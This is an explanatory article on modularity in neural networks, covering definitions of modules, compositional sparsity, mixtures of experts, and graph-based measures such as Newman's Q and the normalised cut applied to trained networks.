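# Modularity in neural networks: definitions, measures and effects on generalisation

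## What are modules, and why might they help a network generalise?

In machine learning, modularity is the degree to which a neural network divides into parts, called modules, that each do a distinct job and pass little information to one another. What one module passes to another is called an interface. Researchers hope that modular networks will learn from fewer examples, cope better with unfamiliar combinations of familiar things, and be easier to understand and repair. Sun and Guyon (2023) find no universal definition of modularity in their survey, *Modularity in Deep Learning*. Béna and Goodman (2021), in *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization*, compare it to beauty in art, which everyone values but nobody can define. Modularity is hard to define partly because the word covers several properties, and a network can have one without the others.

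### Networks, training and error

A neural network is a function f(x; θ), where x is the input, such as the pixels of an image, and θ is a list of adjustable numbers called weights. Its basic unit is the neuron, which multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the results and a constant, and applies a simple nonlinear function to the sum, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. The result is the neuron's activation. Neurons are arranged in layers, and each layer takes the previous layer's activations as its input. The last layer produces the network's output. The layers between the input and the last layer are called hidden layers.

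Training starts from random weights and a set of examples with known answers. A loss function measures how far the network's answers are from the correct ones. Gradient descent then calculates how to change each weight to lower the loss and adjusts all the weights slightly, usually using a small batch of examples at a time. One pass through all the training examples is an epoch. The standard loss depends only on the outputs, so two networks that give the same answers to the training examples have the same loss, however different they are inside.

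A network generalises if it also does well on examples not used in training. Its error on those examples is the test error. Usually they come from the same source as the training examples, so the test is "in distribution". Out-of-distribution generalisation is good performance on kinds of input that training did not cover. The variety that matters most here is systematic generalisation, also called compositional generalisation, which means handling new combinations of familiar parts. For example, a network trained on white spheres and red cubes generalises systematically if it correctly labels a white cube.

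### Two digits and one bit

A small task from *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints* (Béna and Goodman, 2025) makes a good running example. A network receives images of two handwritten digits and must output the first digit if both are even or both are odd, and the second otherwise. For 4 and 8 the answer is 4, and for 0 and 3 it is 3.

Someone designing a solution by hand would build two digit-readers, one for each image. Each reader would identify its own digit and send the other a single bit, "even" or "odd". Comparing the two bits determines which reader should give the answer. Neither reader needs to receive anything else about the other image, such as the digit's slant or which of the five even digits it shows.

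In the example, the word "modular" can describe three different things. A modular task is one whose correct answer can be computed by combining simpler functions, each needing only part of the input. This property belongs to the task and doesn't depend on any network. If the rule were instead to return the first digit when the same person wrote both, the inputs and possible answers would be unchanged, but the readers would have to compare handwriting, and one bit from each would no longer be enough. Sun and Guyon likewise distinguish breaking an objective into sub-objectives from breaking a network into parts.

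Structural modularity is the degree to which connections are dense or strong within groups of neurons and sparse or weak between them. One can measure it from the weights without running the network. Functional modularity is the degree to which different parts of a network do different jobs that can be disturbed separately. In the example, damage to one reader should spoil the reading of one digit and leave the reading of the other intact. One has to test the reading of each digit separately, because the overall score is a poor guide to functional modularity. With one reader gone, the other can still identify its digit but no longer receives the parity bit, so the network fails the task as a whole even if its division of labour was perfect.

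Béna and Goodman found on this task that structural modularity does not in general guarantee specialised parts. If two sparsely connected groups of neurons both receive both images, one group may read both. Even if each group receives only one image, the connections between the groups may carry far more information than parity.

### The case for modules

The intuitive argument is that a network has fewer cases to learn if it learns the parts of a problem separately. Two digits make 100 possible pairs. A network that treated every pair as a separate case would have to learn all 100, while two modules that each read one digit would have to learn only ten cases each. In general, k parts with n settings each can combine in n to the power k ways, but learning the parts one by one means learning only n times k settings. Six digits, for example, make a million combinations from sixty settings. If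 the same module can read the digit in every position, it needs to learn only ten.

Now suppose that the training examples never show a 4 followed by a 7. The pair is new to the network as a whole, but the first reader was trained on 4s next to other digits, the second was trained on 7s, and the comparison of parities was trained on many cases of "even, odd". So an input can be out of distribution for the whole network and in distribution for every part, provided that the interface carries no information that would make the input new to one of the parts. If the first reader also passed on the shape of its digit, the second would receive a combination that was absent from its training.

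Engineers also value modules for the operations they permit. *Modularity is the Bedrock of Natural and Artificial Intelligence* (Salatiello, 2026) lists several from the design literature, including splitting up a problem, replacing a part with a better one, adding or removing parts, and reusing a part in another system. In the digit example, one could replace the first reader with one for Roman numerals and leave the second unchanged, as long as the new reader still outputs parity. Sun and Guyon add that when different modules hold different knowledge, correcting one piece is less likely to damage the rest.

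All this assumes that the task can be split and that the network has found the split. The weakest premise of the counting argument is that a monolithic network, one with no built-in division into modules, has to learn each combination separately. Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025) tested this premise in *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*. They created families of tasks in which each task combines K components chosen from M, so the number of tasks grows roughly as M to the power K. They trained ordinary fully connected networks on some of the combinations and tested them on the rest. With enough training tasks and neurons, the networks succeeded. For 16 components taken three at a time, their predictions accounted for 95 to 100 per cent of the variation in the correct outputs on combinations not used in training. The number of training tasks needed grew more slowly than the total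 number of tasks.

Generalisation depended on how well training covered the components. A network cannot learn a component that never appears in training, and generalisation also suffers when components appear only in isolated groups. So the exponential number of combinations is a good argument against memorising, but it does not show that modules must be built in. The plain networks evidently carried information about the components, since Redhardt and colleagues could identify those in the current task from a simple weighted sum of the hidden activations. This measurement does not show whether the networks also processed the components separately.

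### Same answers, different insides

A deeper reason to doubt that training will produce modules is that the loss function depends only on the network's outputs. Training therefore does not directly favour two separate modules, one for each digit, over another arrangement that gives the same answers. A network could solve the digit task with a hundred detectors, one for each pair of digits. It could also recognise a 4 with one set of neurons when the neighbouring digit is even and another set when it is odd.

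In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) suspect that ordinary training often produces representations that are fractured and entangled. A representation is fractured when the network computes one concept in several disconnected places, and entangled when things that ought to be independent affect one another. They compare this to spaghetti code, in contrast to clean software that defines each function once and reuses it.

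Kumar and colleagues' evidence comes from very small networks that each draw a single picture. The input is a pixel's position and the output is its colour, so running the network on every position produces the whole image. Plotting a hidden neuron's activation at every position also gives a picture. Some of the networks came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred images by repeatedly picking the ones they liked, with no fixed target. They trained another network by gradient descent to reproduce a skull drawn by one of the Picbreeder networks. It did so almost exactly, but the two networks had little in common internally. The bred network built its skull from simple, regular patterns, and changing a single weight in it varied the picture in a meaningful way far more often than in the trained network.

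The two networks agree on practically every possible input, so no test score on this task could distinguish them. The example therefore shows that test scores can miss differences in internal structure, but it doesn't show that the messy structure made performance any worse. The claim that fracture harms generalisation in large models is a hypothesis, and Kumar and colleagues present it as one.

A follow-up offers some indirect support. In *Are UFOs Real?*, Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison with a butterfly. They then trained a second network to compress the first network's activations, and penalised the first when its activations compressed badly. The first network's internal patterns became visibly more regular. They also applied the penalty to a small transformer, the kind of network behind current language models, as it learned division modulo 97. It reached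 99 per cent accuracy on unseen problems in about a twelfth of the steps it needed with only a standard penalty on large weights. Here regular internal patterns and early generalisation went together. But regularity is a looser property than modularity, and activations can be easy to compress without belonging to separate parts.

### Simon, Fodor and the first expert networks

In *The Architecture of Complexity*, Simon (1962) argued that complex systems usually consist of subsystems within subsystems, and explained why with a parable about two watchmakers who are often interrupted by the telephone. Their watches have about 1,000 parts each. Tempus assembles each watch in one go, and an unfinished watch falls apart whenever he puts it down. Hora builds stable sub-assemblies of about ten parts, joins ten of those into a larger one, and joins ten of the larger ones into a watch. Simon roughly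 estimated that if there is a 1% chance of interruption each time a part is added, Tempus takes about 4,000 times as long as Hora to finish a watch.

Simon called systems of this sort nearly decomposable, meaning that the interactions between their subsystems are weak but not negligible. His example was a building whose rooms have well-insulated walls and are divided into cubicles by thin partitions. If the cubicles start at different temperatures, those within a room even out in a few hours, while the whole building takes days. In the short run each room behaves almost independently, and in the long run it affects the others only through its average temperature. In a table of the rates of heat flow between cubicles, grouped by room, the large numbers form blocks along the diagonal. A table of the weights between neurons, grouped by module, has the same pattern in a structurally modular network.

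The analogy is imperfect because a weak flow of heat has a weak effect, whereas flipping the parity bit, a tiny message, switches the answer from one digit to the other. Simon also cautioned that people may fail to notice or understand complex systems that are not built out of subsystems, if such systems exist, so the modular systems that science describes may be a biased sample.

Two decades later Fodor (1983), in *The Modularity of Mind*, brought the idea into psychology. He listed nine marks of a mental module, the most important of which was informational encapsulation, meaning that the module cannot access information stored elsewhere in the mind while it works. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind* (2009) illustrates this with the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which two equal lines with different arrowheads still look unequal even to someone who has just measured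 them. Fodor held that perception and language are modular and that reasoning is not. Some later writers have extended modules to the whole mind, while others doubt them even in perception, where people who see one flash and hear two beeps often report two flashes. Fodor's work brought a change of emphasis to the study of networks, from how strongly the parts interact, which is Simon's test, to what information a part can use. Béna and Goodman base their measures of functional modularity partly on Fodor's list.

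In 1991 Jacobs, Jordan and colleagues, in *Adaptive Mixtures of Local Experts*, proposed a training method that uses modules to reduce interference between sub-tasks. When a single network learns different sub-tasks on different occasions, the weight changes that help with one tend to undo what it has learned about another. They used several small networks, called experts, and a gating network that sets how much each expert counts for a given input. Earlier designs had blended the experts' outputs and measured the error of the blend, E = ‖d − Σ pᵢoᵢ‖², where d is the desired output, oᵢ the output of expert i and pᵢ its share. Under that rule each expert has to cancel whatever error the others leave, so a change in one shifts the target for all the rest. Jacobs and colleagues instead had the gating network select one expert at random, with probabilities pᵢ, and minimised the expected error,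 E = Σ pᵢ‖d − oᵢ‖². Each expert is then trained to produce the whole answer by itself. Training raises pᵢ for a case when expert i's error is below the weighted average of all the experts' errors, and lowers it when the error is above that average.

Jacobs and colleagues tested a refined version of this rule on four vowels spoken by 75 people. Mixtures of four or eight experts reached the target error in about 1,100 epochs, whereas ordinary networks of similar size took 2,200 to 2,400. But the modules did not measurably improve generalisation, as every system scored 90 per cent on new speakers. Jacobs and colleagues attributed this to the data, in which small shifts of the decision boundary did not change which vowels were misclassified. Nowlan and Hinton, in *Evaluation of Adaptive Mixtures of Competing Experts*, did report better generalisation from the experts on many variations of a more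 complex vowel task. In every run of Jacobs and colleagues' 1991 experiment, all but two or three of the experts contributed practically nothing, an early case of idle modules.

### Built in or emergent

In an expert network, the designer sets the modules before training starts. Other modules emerge during training. In a fully connected network, for example, some neurons may come to process the first digit and others the second. Salatiello adds a third kind to these architectural and emergent modules, counting the layers and neurons of any deep network as "implicit" modules. By that standard every deep network is modular, so implicit modules do little to explain why some networks generalise better than others.

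Modules can be partly designed and partly learned. Jacobs and colleagues fixed the number of experts in advance but left it to training to decide which expert would handle which vowels. The architecture determines only where a division of labour could form, so researchers have to examine the trained network to see whether one did. In Salatiello's reading of the literature, networks with built-in modules handle new combinations well only when the designers know how the task divides and use that knowledge to assign the modules. When the division is unknown, the modules often fail to specialise and the advantage becomes unreliable. A designer who gives each half of a network its own digit has already supplied much of the solution, so some of the gain credited to modules may come from the designer's knowledge of the task.

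## What does it mean for a network to be a composition of functions?

A network with three layers computes f₃(f₂(f₁(x))), a composition of functions with one function for each layer. Composition alone is far too weak to define a module, because one can write any function as a composition in many ways. It still seems a natural starting point for an exact definition, since each function has its own inputs and outputs, but most of the work is in choosing what other conditions a module must meet.

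### Three ways to combine modules

The simplest arrangement is a sequence, g(f(x)), in which g receives only the output of f. If f identifies the digit in an image and g maps a digit to "even" or "odd", then g(f(x)) gives the parity of a handwritten digit. Sun and Guyon give the example of reading text in photographs, where a detector finds the text and a recogniser then reads it. When such a pipeline fails, engineers can often trace the fault to one stage and fix it without changing the others.

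Modules in parallel work on the input separately. The network then adds their outputs, f₁(x) + f₂(x), or joins them into a longer list, [f₁(x), f₂(x)]. Sun and Guyon describe a recogniser for Amharic characters that has one part for the consonant and another for the vowel, and the joined answers identify the character. Engineers often use sums when they adjust a trained network. They keep a layer fixed and add the output of a small new module to that layer's output.

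In the conditional form, a router gives each module a score αᵢ that depends on the input, and the network computes Σ αᵢ(x)fᵢ(x). The scores are all 0 or 1 under hard routing, and fractions that add up to 1 under soft routing. For example, if f₁(x) = x and f₂(x) = −x, a hard router that picks f₂ whenever x is negative and f₁ otherwise makes the network compute the absolute value of x, so −2 gives 2. For the same input, a soft router with scores of 0.1 and 0.9 would give 1.6.

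The hand-designed solution to the two-digit task uses all three forms of composition. Two readers run in parallel and output the digits D₁ and D₂. A parity function is then applied in sequence to each reader's output. The comparison of the parities, P = (D₁ + D₂) mod 2, acts as a hard router. The answer is (1 − P)D₁ + P·D₂, which equals D₁ if the parities match and D₂ if they differ. If D₁ is 4 and D₂ is 7, P is 1 and the answer is 7.

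### Formal definitions

Salatiello calls a model modular if it has the form f(x) = φ(m₁(x), …, m_M(x)), where each mᵢ is a module with its own parameters and φ combines their outputs. Usually, a routing function r also determines which modules are active and an aggregation function g combines them, so that f(x) = g(r(x)). A module may use only part of x. The formula can also be nested or applied repeatedly, so it covers sequences and networks with loops.

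*Modular Deep Learning* (Pfeiffer et al., 2023) sorts modular designs by four choices: what each module computes, how the router selects modules, how the network aggregates their outputs, and how training proceeds. To process an input, the network computes the routing scores, runs the modules and aggregates the results. The scores may depend on the input or on a label such as the task's name. Designers can fix the routing in advance if they know which module should do what, or let the network learn it. They can train the modules together with the rest of the network, one after another as new tasks arrive, or as additions to a network that has already been trained.

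A module that modifies a trained function can change its weights, add something to its input, or process its output. Pfeiffer and colleagues show that all three amount to adding a new term to the original output. For a layer that multiplies its input x by a matrix W, changing the weights by V gives (W + V)x = Wx + Vx, which is the old layer and a new module in parallel. So whether two modules are in sequence or in parallel depends partly on how one writes the function.

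The type of routing affects how independent the modules can be. Under soft routing, every module contributes to every answer, so each training step changes all of them, which Pfeiffer and colleagues argue limits modularity. Hard routing changes only the active modules but is harder to train. A tiny change in the router's weights usually leaves its selection the same, so the gradient is usually zero, and designers use reinforcement learning or smooth approximations instead. A common compromise is to run only the few modules with the highest scores and average their outputs, weighted by score.

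Every function satisfies Salatiello's formula, because the formula allows a single module m₁ to be the whole network and φ to return its input unchanged. Salatiello rules out such cases only in the verbal description, where modules typically specialise, interact sparsely and work largely independently of one another. Pfeiffer and colleagues likewise define modularity as a correspondence between strongly interconnected components and the functions they perform. These verbal conditions need to be made exact.

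### One function, many factorisations

Suppose a network computes g(f(x)), and let R be any invertible map, with an inverse R⁻¹ that exactly undoes it. Then g(f(x)) = g(R⁻¹(R(f(x)))), so we can also split the network into a front part that applies f and then R, and a back part that applies R⁻¹ and then g. Both splits give the same output for every input, but in the second, the front part passes R(f(x)) to the back part instead of f(x).

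In the digit example, suppose two neurons at the interface hold the parities a and b, each 0 or 1. A rotation by 45 degrees replaces them with (a + b)/√2 and (b − a)/√2. Neither neuron alone now reliably gives the parity of either digit, but together they still determine both. R could even be an encryption scheme, in which case the back part would start by decrypting its input.

The architecture limits which maps can be inserted between layers and absorbed into the weights without changing the network's output. If two weight matrices follow each other directly, the weights can absorb any invertible matrix R, because W₂W₁ = (W₂R⁻¹)(RW₁). If each neuron in between replaces negative numbers with zero, the neurons can still be reordered, or one can be scaled up and its outgoing weights scaled down to match, but a rotation usually changes the output. A trained network may still represent a quantity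 in a subspace, a set of directions in activation space that need not line up with single neurons, so some tests for modules first learn a rotation.

The computation can also be divided differently between the parts. The network is still a composition if the front part computes g(f(x)) and the back part only copies the result.

Requiring simple parts does not solve the problem if "simple" only means having one input. Kolmogorov and Arnold proved in the 1950s that every continuous function on a cube, where each of n variables lies between 0 and 1, has the form

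f(x₁, …, xₙ) = Σᵢ Φᵢ(Σⱼ φᵢⱼ(xⱼ)),

where i runs from 0 to 2n, j runs from 1 to n, and every Φᵢ and φᵢⱼ is a continuous function of one variable. For two variables this takes five outer functions and ten inner ones. Multiplication gives a feel for why it is possible: for positive numbers, xy = exp(log x + log y), so the variables meet only in an addition. The inner functions can be the same for every f, in which case they reveal nothing about the particular task. The price is roughness, since in general the one-variable functions cannot all be smooth even when f is.

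### Parts with few inputs

A stricter condition limits the number of parts as well as the number of inputs to each. Danhofer, D'Ascenzo and colleagues (2025), in *Position: A Theory of Deep Learning Must Include Compositional Sparsity*, call a function of d variables compositionally sparse if one can build it from parts that each take at most a small, fixed number of inputs, and if the number of parts grows only polynomially with d. The idea goes back to work by Poggio, Mhaskar and colleagues (2016), in *Why and When Can Deep – but Not Shallow – Networks Avoid the Curse of Dimensionality*. Their main example is a tree with eight inputs:

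f(x₁, …, x₈) = h₇(h₅(h₁(x₁, x₂), h₂(x₃, x₄)), h₆(h₃(x₅, x₆), h₄(x₇, x₈))).

A table of a general function of eight variables, each with ten possible values, has 100 million entries. The tree needs only seven tables of 100 entries, or 700 entries in all. Poggio and colleagues proved a similar contrast for neurons. Let ε be the largest acceptable error and m the number of continuous derivatives that the functions have. To approximate any such function of n variables, a shallow network, with one hidden layer, needs on the order of ε^(−n/m) neurons. If the function has the tree structure, a deep network wired like the tree needs on the order of (n − 1)ε^(−2/m). With n = 8, m = 1 and ε = 0.1, these formulas also give 100 million and 700, ignoring constant factors. The exponential growth of the shallow network with n is known as the curse of dimensionality.

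Depth helps because each group of neurons has to approximate only a function of two variables, and the next group can use its output instead of the raw inputs. A shallow network has no such intermediate outputs. The argument also requires a limit on how much errors grow. If no part magnifies a difference in its inputs by more than a factor K, an early error grows by at most that factor at each later stage. The deep network's connections must include those of the tree, but it can have others too.

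The bound for shallow networks is the best possible for smooth functions in general, but not necessarily for every compositional function. Addition, for instance, is compositional, and depth brings no advantage there. Poggio and colleagues cite examples by Telgarsky and by Eldan and Shamir of other functions for which a shallower network provably needs exponentially many neurons. Smoothness also matters, because a part with d inputs and m derivatives needs about ε^(−d/m) neurons. Even a part with a single input needs many neurons if it is rough enough, so the Kolmogorov–Arnold theorem does not reduce the number of neurons in general.

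Danhofer and colleagues proved that every efficiently computable function is compositionally sparse. A function is efficiently computable if it can be computed in a number of steps that grows polynomially with the size of the input. *Efficient Turing Computability, Compositionally Sparse DAGs, and Neural Approximation* (Poggio, 2025), which lists GPT-5 as a co-author, sets out the construction for inputs and outputs of finite precision. At each step of a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, the new content of a memory cell depends only on a few symbols and the machine's current state. Writing out all the steps therefore gives a circuit of polynomial size in which each logic gate has at most three inputs. Replacing each gate with a small group of neurons that imitates it turns the circuit into a deep network.

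This helps explain why deep networks can represent so many useful functions. It also means that compositional sparsity cannot define a modular task, since practical encryption schemes have it as much as the digit task does, and a gate with three inputs seldom has a recognisable role.

*Comprehensive OOS Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms with Statistical Decision Theory* (2024) disputes how widely the idea applies. Its counterexample is the path of a mass under the gravity of several others, which does not come from a few functions that each depend on a few inputs. The formal definition can still cover this case, because a simulation can add up the pulls from single bodies at each of many short time steps. This involves a great many functions, but each has few inputs. The counterexample does weaken the looser claim that practical problems consist of a few simple parts. Poggio and colleagues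 said in 2016 that they could not explain why such problems should be common, and conjectured that the wiring of the human cortex leads people to pose them.

Sparse decompositions are not unique either. Both (x₁x₂)(x₃x₄) and ((x₁x₂)x₃)x₄ compute the same product from parts with two inputs. Danhofer and colleagues regard which decomposition a trained network will learn as an open question. Training may also fail to find any of them. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, there are families of small circuits that no efficient algorithm can learn from inputs and outputs alone. Learning becomes much easier if the training data include examples for each part, which in the digit task would mean the parity of each digit as well as the final answer.

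### Interfaces, reuse and replacement

A narrow interface, where f passes on much less information than it receives, is closer to the everyday idea of a module. Its width has to be measured in bits rather than neurons, because a single activation of 0.47 can encode both a 4 and a 7. Measuring in bits also removes the problem of the invertible map, since R(f(x)) and f(x) carry the same information. But narrowness alone is too easy to achieve, because any digit classifier can be split just before its output, where only one digit is passed on.

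Reuse means applying the same function in several places, and it can save many neurons. Poggio and colleagues consider a quadratic expression in two variables, raised to the power 1,024. A deep network can compute the quadratic with nine neurons and square the result ten times with three neurons each time, for a total of 39. By their count, a shallow network can do it with 2,049. But reuse is a poor requirement for a module. The comparison of parities in the digit task happens only once, but it is as distinct a job as reading a digit.

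A more demanding test is whether one part can be replaced without retraining the others. Sun and Guyon cite work in which researchers split a multi-class classifier into yes-or-no modules, one per class, and recombined them into a new classifier without further training. Pfeiffer and colleagues give the example of Guaraní, which has no annotated sentences for training a grammatical parser. Engineers can instead train one module for Guaraní and another for parsing, then use them together. This works partly because both modules sit between frozen layers of the same network, which keep the format of the activations roughly fixed. Without a shared format, a replacement fails even if the new part does the right job. For example, inserting an R into one network makes its front part incompatible with the back part of another. Whether a part is replaceable therefore depends on the format it shares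 with the other parts, and cannot be established by examining that part alone.

One could also define modularity by how much of a network must change when the task changes. A change from one version of a task, with loss L₁, to another, with loss L₂, is modular if there are two networks, one that does well on each loss, whose weights differ only inside a single module. For example, if the digit rule became "return the second digit when the parities match", only the comparison would need new weights.

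Spare capacity undermines this definition. Suppose that a tenth of the network's weights are enough for either task. One can then use that tenth for L₁, overwrite it for L₂ and leave the other nine tenths unchanged, so any two tasks would differ by "one module". Counting the changed weights instead does not help much, because the count would probably reflect how few weights the easier task needs. One could first discard the irrelevant weights, but then the result depends on how one defines "irrelevant", and a network might meet that definition on a technicality. A tangled network may also need few changes for one switch between tasks, so a fair test would have to use many switches.

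### Four cases

The conditions give different verdicts on some familiar designs.

| Part | Narrow interface | Few inputs | Reuse | Replaceable without retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional filter | One number per position | Yes | Yes | Usually not |
| Fully connected layer in a stack | Usually not | No | No | No |
| Expert in a mixture of experts | Usually not | No | Yes, across inputs | Usually not |
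| Hand-designed digit reader | One bit to the other reader | One image of the two | If both images share a reader | Yes |

A convolutional filter computes a number from a small patch of an image, such as 3 by 3 pixels, and repeats this across the image with the same weights. Poggio and colleagues tested whether the small patches or the shared weights contribute more to performance. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, they trained one five-layer convolutional network with shared weights and another with separate weights at every position. Both clearly outperformed fully connected networks of two and five layers, so the small patches accounted for most of the advantage on this dataset. A trained filter is still hard to replace, because later layers have learned to use its particular output.

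A fully connected layer is part of a composition but meets none of the other conditions. Each of its neurons takes every activation of the previous layer as input, and the next layer depends on the exact format of the layer's output.

In a mixture of experts, the router does the job of Jacobs and colleagues' gating network. An expert usually receives the whole list of activations and returns a list of the same length. The router can reuse an expert for many inputs, but designers of large language models usually make it spread inputs evenly across the experts to keep all the hardware busy. Pfeiffer and colleagues warn that several experts may then have to learn the same concept.

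The hand-designed digit reader does best, although it takes every pixel of its image as input. "Few inputs" must therefore either mean few compared with the whole task or apply to the smaller functions inside the reader. A trained network with the same wiring might not do as well, because its readers may pass each other more information than parity.

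## Can modules be found from the pattern of weights?

If a network for the two-digit task contains two readers that exchange a single bit, its weights might form two dense blocks, one for each reader, with little between them. Network science, which studies systems of connections such as friendships and food webs, has standard tools for finding such blocks. To use them, one turns the neural network into a graph and then scores possible ways of dividing it.

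### From network to graph

A graph is a set of points, called vertices, with lines, called edges, between some of them. Each edge can have a weight. *Clusterability in Neural Networks* (Filan, Casper and colleagues, 2021) turns a network into a graph by making every neuron a vertex, including the input pixels and the outputs. Edges connect neurons in adjacent layers, and each edge's weight is the absolute value of the connection's weight, so 0.7 and −0.7 both become 0.7. The edges have no direction, and the graph leaves out the biases, the constants that neurons add to their sums. For a convolutional network, each vertex is a channel, meaning all the outputs of one filter, and an edge's weight is the sum of the absolute weights that link two channels.

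Neurons in the same layer have no edges between them, so a densely connected group has to include neurons from more than one layer. For example, a small network might have two layers of four neurons, with the left half of each layer in group A and the right half in group B. Connections within a group have weight 1, and connections between the groups have weight w. Each neuron then has two edges of weight 1 and two of weight w, so its degree (the sum of its edge weights) is 2 + 2w.

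### Newman's Q

Newman argues in *Modularity and community structure in networks* (2006) that a good division of a network should have fewer edges between groups than one would expect by chance. Minimising the total weight between groups is not enough, because putting every vertex in one group leaves nothing between groups. Even if that is forbidden, the division with the least weight between groups often splits off a single vertex.

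Newman and Girvan had turned this idea into a score in *Finding and evaluating community structure in networks* (2004). For each group g, let e be the share of all edge weight that lies inside the group, and let a be the share of all edge ends that belong to its vertices. If the ends were paired at random, a share of about a² would fall inside the group. The score adds up the differences:

Q = Σ (e_g − a_g²).

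In the eight-neuron example, a share 1/(1 + w) of the weight lies inside the groups. Each group has half the edge ends, so the expected share is ¼ + ¼ = ½, and so Q = 1/(1 + w) − ½ = ½(1 − w)/(1 + w).

The same formula applies to two groups of N neurons, where each group is fully connected inside and a fraction p of the possible connections between the groups are present. There are 2N² connections inside the groups and 2pN² between them, so Q = ½(1 − p)/(1 + p). When p is 1, the groups are indistinguishable and Q is 0. When p is 0.1, Q is about 0.41, and when p is 0.01, it is about 0.49. The maximum Q for two equal groups is 0.5, and for g equal groups it is 1 − 1/g.

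Q changes very little near its maximum. Reducing p from 0.01 to 0.0001 removes 99 of every 100 connections between the groups but raises Q only from 0.490 to 0.4999.

If the groups are unknown, one must search for the division with the highest Q. Newman's method uses a matrix in which each entry is the weight between two vertices minus the weight expected by chance. Multiplying an eigenvector by the matrix only scales it by a constant, called the eigenvalue. Newman computes the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue, puts the vertices with positive entries in one group and the rest in the other, and then tries to split each group again. The procedure stops when no split raises Q. The method recovered exactly the two factions into which a karate club later split from a graph of friendships among its members.

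According to *Quality functions in community detection* (2007), Q values of about 0.3 to 0.4 usually indicate well-defined groups in practice. But a search over a huge number of divisions will find some that score well by chance, so even a random graph can have a high maximum Q. A value of Q therefore means little until one compares it with the highest Q found for random graphs of the same size.

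### The normalised cut

The normalised cut, or n-cut, is another way to prevent trivial divisions. It divides the weight leaving each group by the group's volume, which is the sum of its neurons' degrees, and adds up these ratios. A low value means the groups are well separated. A single neuron makes a poor group by this measure because all of its weight leaves, giving a ratio of 1.

In the eight-neuron example, each group has volume 8 + 8w, of which 8w goes to the other group. The n-cut is 2w/(1 + w), or about 0.18 when w is 0.1. Dividing by the number of groups gives 0.09, the average share of a group's volume that goes to the other group. *Community detection in graphs* (2009) relates the n-cut to a random walk from vertex to vertex that follows heavy edges more often than light ones. When the n-cut is low, the walk rarely crosses between groups.

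When a network is divided into k groups of equal volume, Q = 1 − (n-cut + 1)/k, so for a given k, a lower n-cut means a higher Q.

No efficient algorithm is known for finding the division with the lowest n-cut. Spectral clustering solves an easier version of the problem (von Luxburg, 2007, *A Tutorial on Spectral Clustering*). It gives each neuron i a number fᵢ instead of a group, with the numbers chosen so that strongly connected neurons get similar ones. The total mismatch is the sum of Aᵢⱼ(fᵢ − fⱼ)² over all pairs, where Aᵢⱼ is the weight of the edge between i and j. The graph Laplacian, L = D − A, encodes this sum, where A is the table of edge weights and D has the degrees on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere.

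To find k groups, the algorithm divides each row of L by the neuron's degree and computes the k eigenvectors with the smallest eigenvalues. Each neuron has one entry in each eigenvector, and these k entries become its coordinates. The standard k-means method then groups neurons whose coordinates are close together. In the eight-neuron example with a small w, the first eigenvector has the same entry for every neuron, and the second has 1 for every neuron in group A and −1 for every neuron in group B, so the groups are easy to see. *Community detection in graphs* points out that, in general, it is unclear how close this shortcut comes to the best division.

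### The gap in the eigenvalues

Spectral clustering requires choosing the number of groups in advance, and the eigenvalues of the graph Laplacian can help with that choice. Von Luxburg proves that the number of zero eigenvalues equals the number of completely disconnected parts of the graph. An eigenvector assigns a number to each node, and its eigenvalue is zero only if all connected nodes have the same number. The numbers must therefore be constant within each part but can differ between parts, which gives one independent eigenvector per part.

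Weak connections between the parts turn all but one of these zeros into small positive numbers. For the eight neurons, the eigenvalues of L are as follows:

| Weight between groups | Eigenvalues |
|---|---|
| w = 0 | 0, 0, 2, 2, 2, 2, 4, 4 |
| w = 0.1 | 0, 0.4, 2.2, 2.2, 2.2, 2.2, 4, 4.4 |
| w = 1 | 0, 4, 4, 4, 4, 4, 4, 8 |

When w is 0.1, two eigenvalues are close to zero and the third is much larger, which suggests two groups. When w is 1, only the zero eigenvalue is well separated from the others, and the graph is a single group. Using this gap, called the eigengap, to choose the number of groups is only a rule of thumb. If a large network has groups of many sizes and degrees of separation, its eigenvalues may rise gradually without a clear gap.

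### Are trained networks clusterable?

Filan and colleagues first applied the n-cut to trained networks in *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), which their later papers superseded. They trained fully connected networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons each to classify small images from MNIST (handwritten digits), Fashion-MNIST (clothes) and CIFAR-10 (photographs, which were shrunk and converted to greyscale). They then continued training while pruning the networks, gradually removing weights until only 10 per cent remained.

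A few large weights among many small ones can give a graph a low n-cut, wherever the large weights are. To control for this, Filan and colleagues randomly shuffled the weights within each layer and clustered the shuffled network in the same way, 320 times for each trained network. If the trained network has a lower n-cut than its shuffled versions, the arrangement of its weights must be responsible, not just their sizes.

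With four groups, seven of the ten digit networks and all ten clothing networks had a lower n-cut than all of their shuffles. Only one of the ten photograph networks did, and five had a higher n-cut than all of their shuffles.

Filan and colleagues also tried dropout, which sets randomly chosen activations to zero during training. It made the networks more clusterable, although one might expect the reverse, since the possible loss of any one input should favour neurons that draw on many. The average n-cut of the digit networks fell from 2.00 to 1.84, and with dropout nine of the ten photograph networks had a lower n-cut than all their shuffled versions.

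The 2021 paper used twelve groups and 50 shuffles, and compared more ways of training. These are its averages for fully connected networks trained on MNIST:

| Training | N-cut | N-cut of shuffles | Share of weight leaving a group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 10.02 | 10.17 | 84% |
| Dropout | 9.97 | 10.30 | 83% |
| Pruning | 8.88 | 9.18 | 74% |
| Pruning and dropout | 8.35 | 9.25 | 70% |
| Pruning and a penalty on the sum of absolute weights | 10.06 | 2.72 | 84% |

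The differences from the shuffles are reliable but small. Even in the most clusterable of these networks, about 70 per cent of a typical group's weight goes to other groups. If the groups have equal volume, that corresponds to a Q of about 0.22, compared with a maximum of 0.92 for twelve groups. The title of the 2020 paper describes pruned networks as "surprisingly modular", but according to its text they are still rather monolithic in absolute terms.

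The results also varied with the architecture and the training method. Networks trained with the penalty in the last row were far less clusterable than their shuffles. After pruning, none of the small convolutional networks was more clusterable than all its shuffles. A larger convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10 was reliably more clusterable than all its shuffles only with both dropout and pruning. But six well-known networks that other researchers had trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, were each more clusterable than at least 99 per cent of their shuffles.

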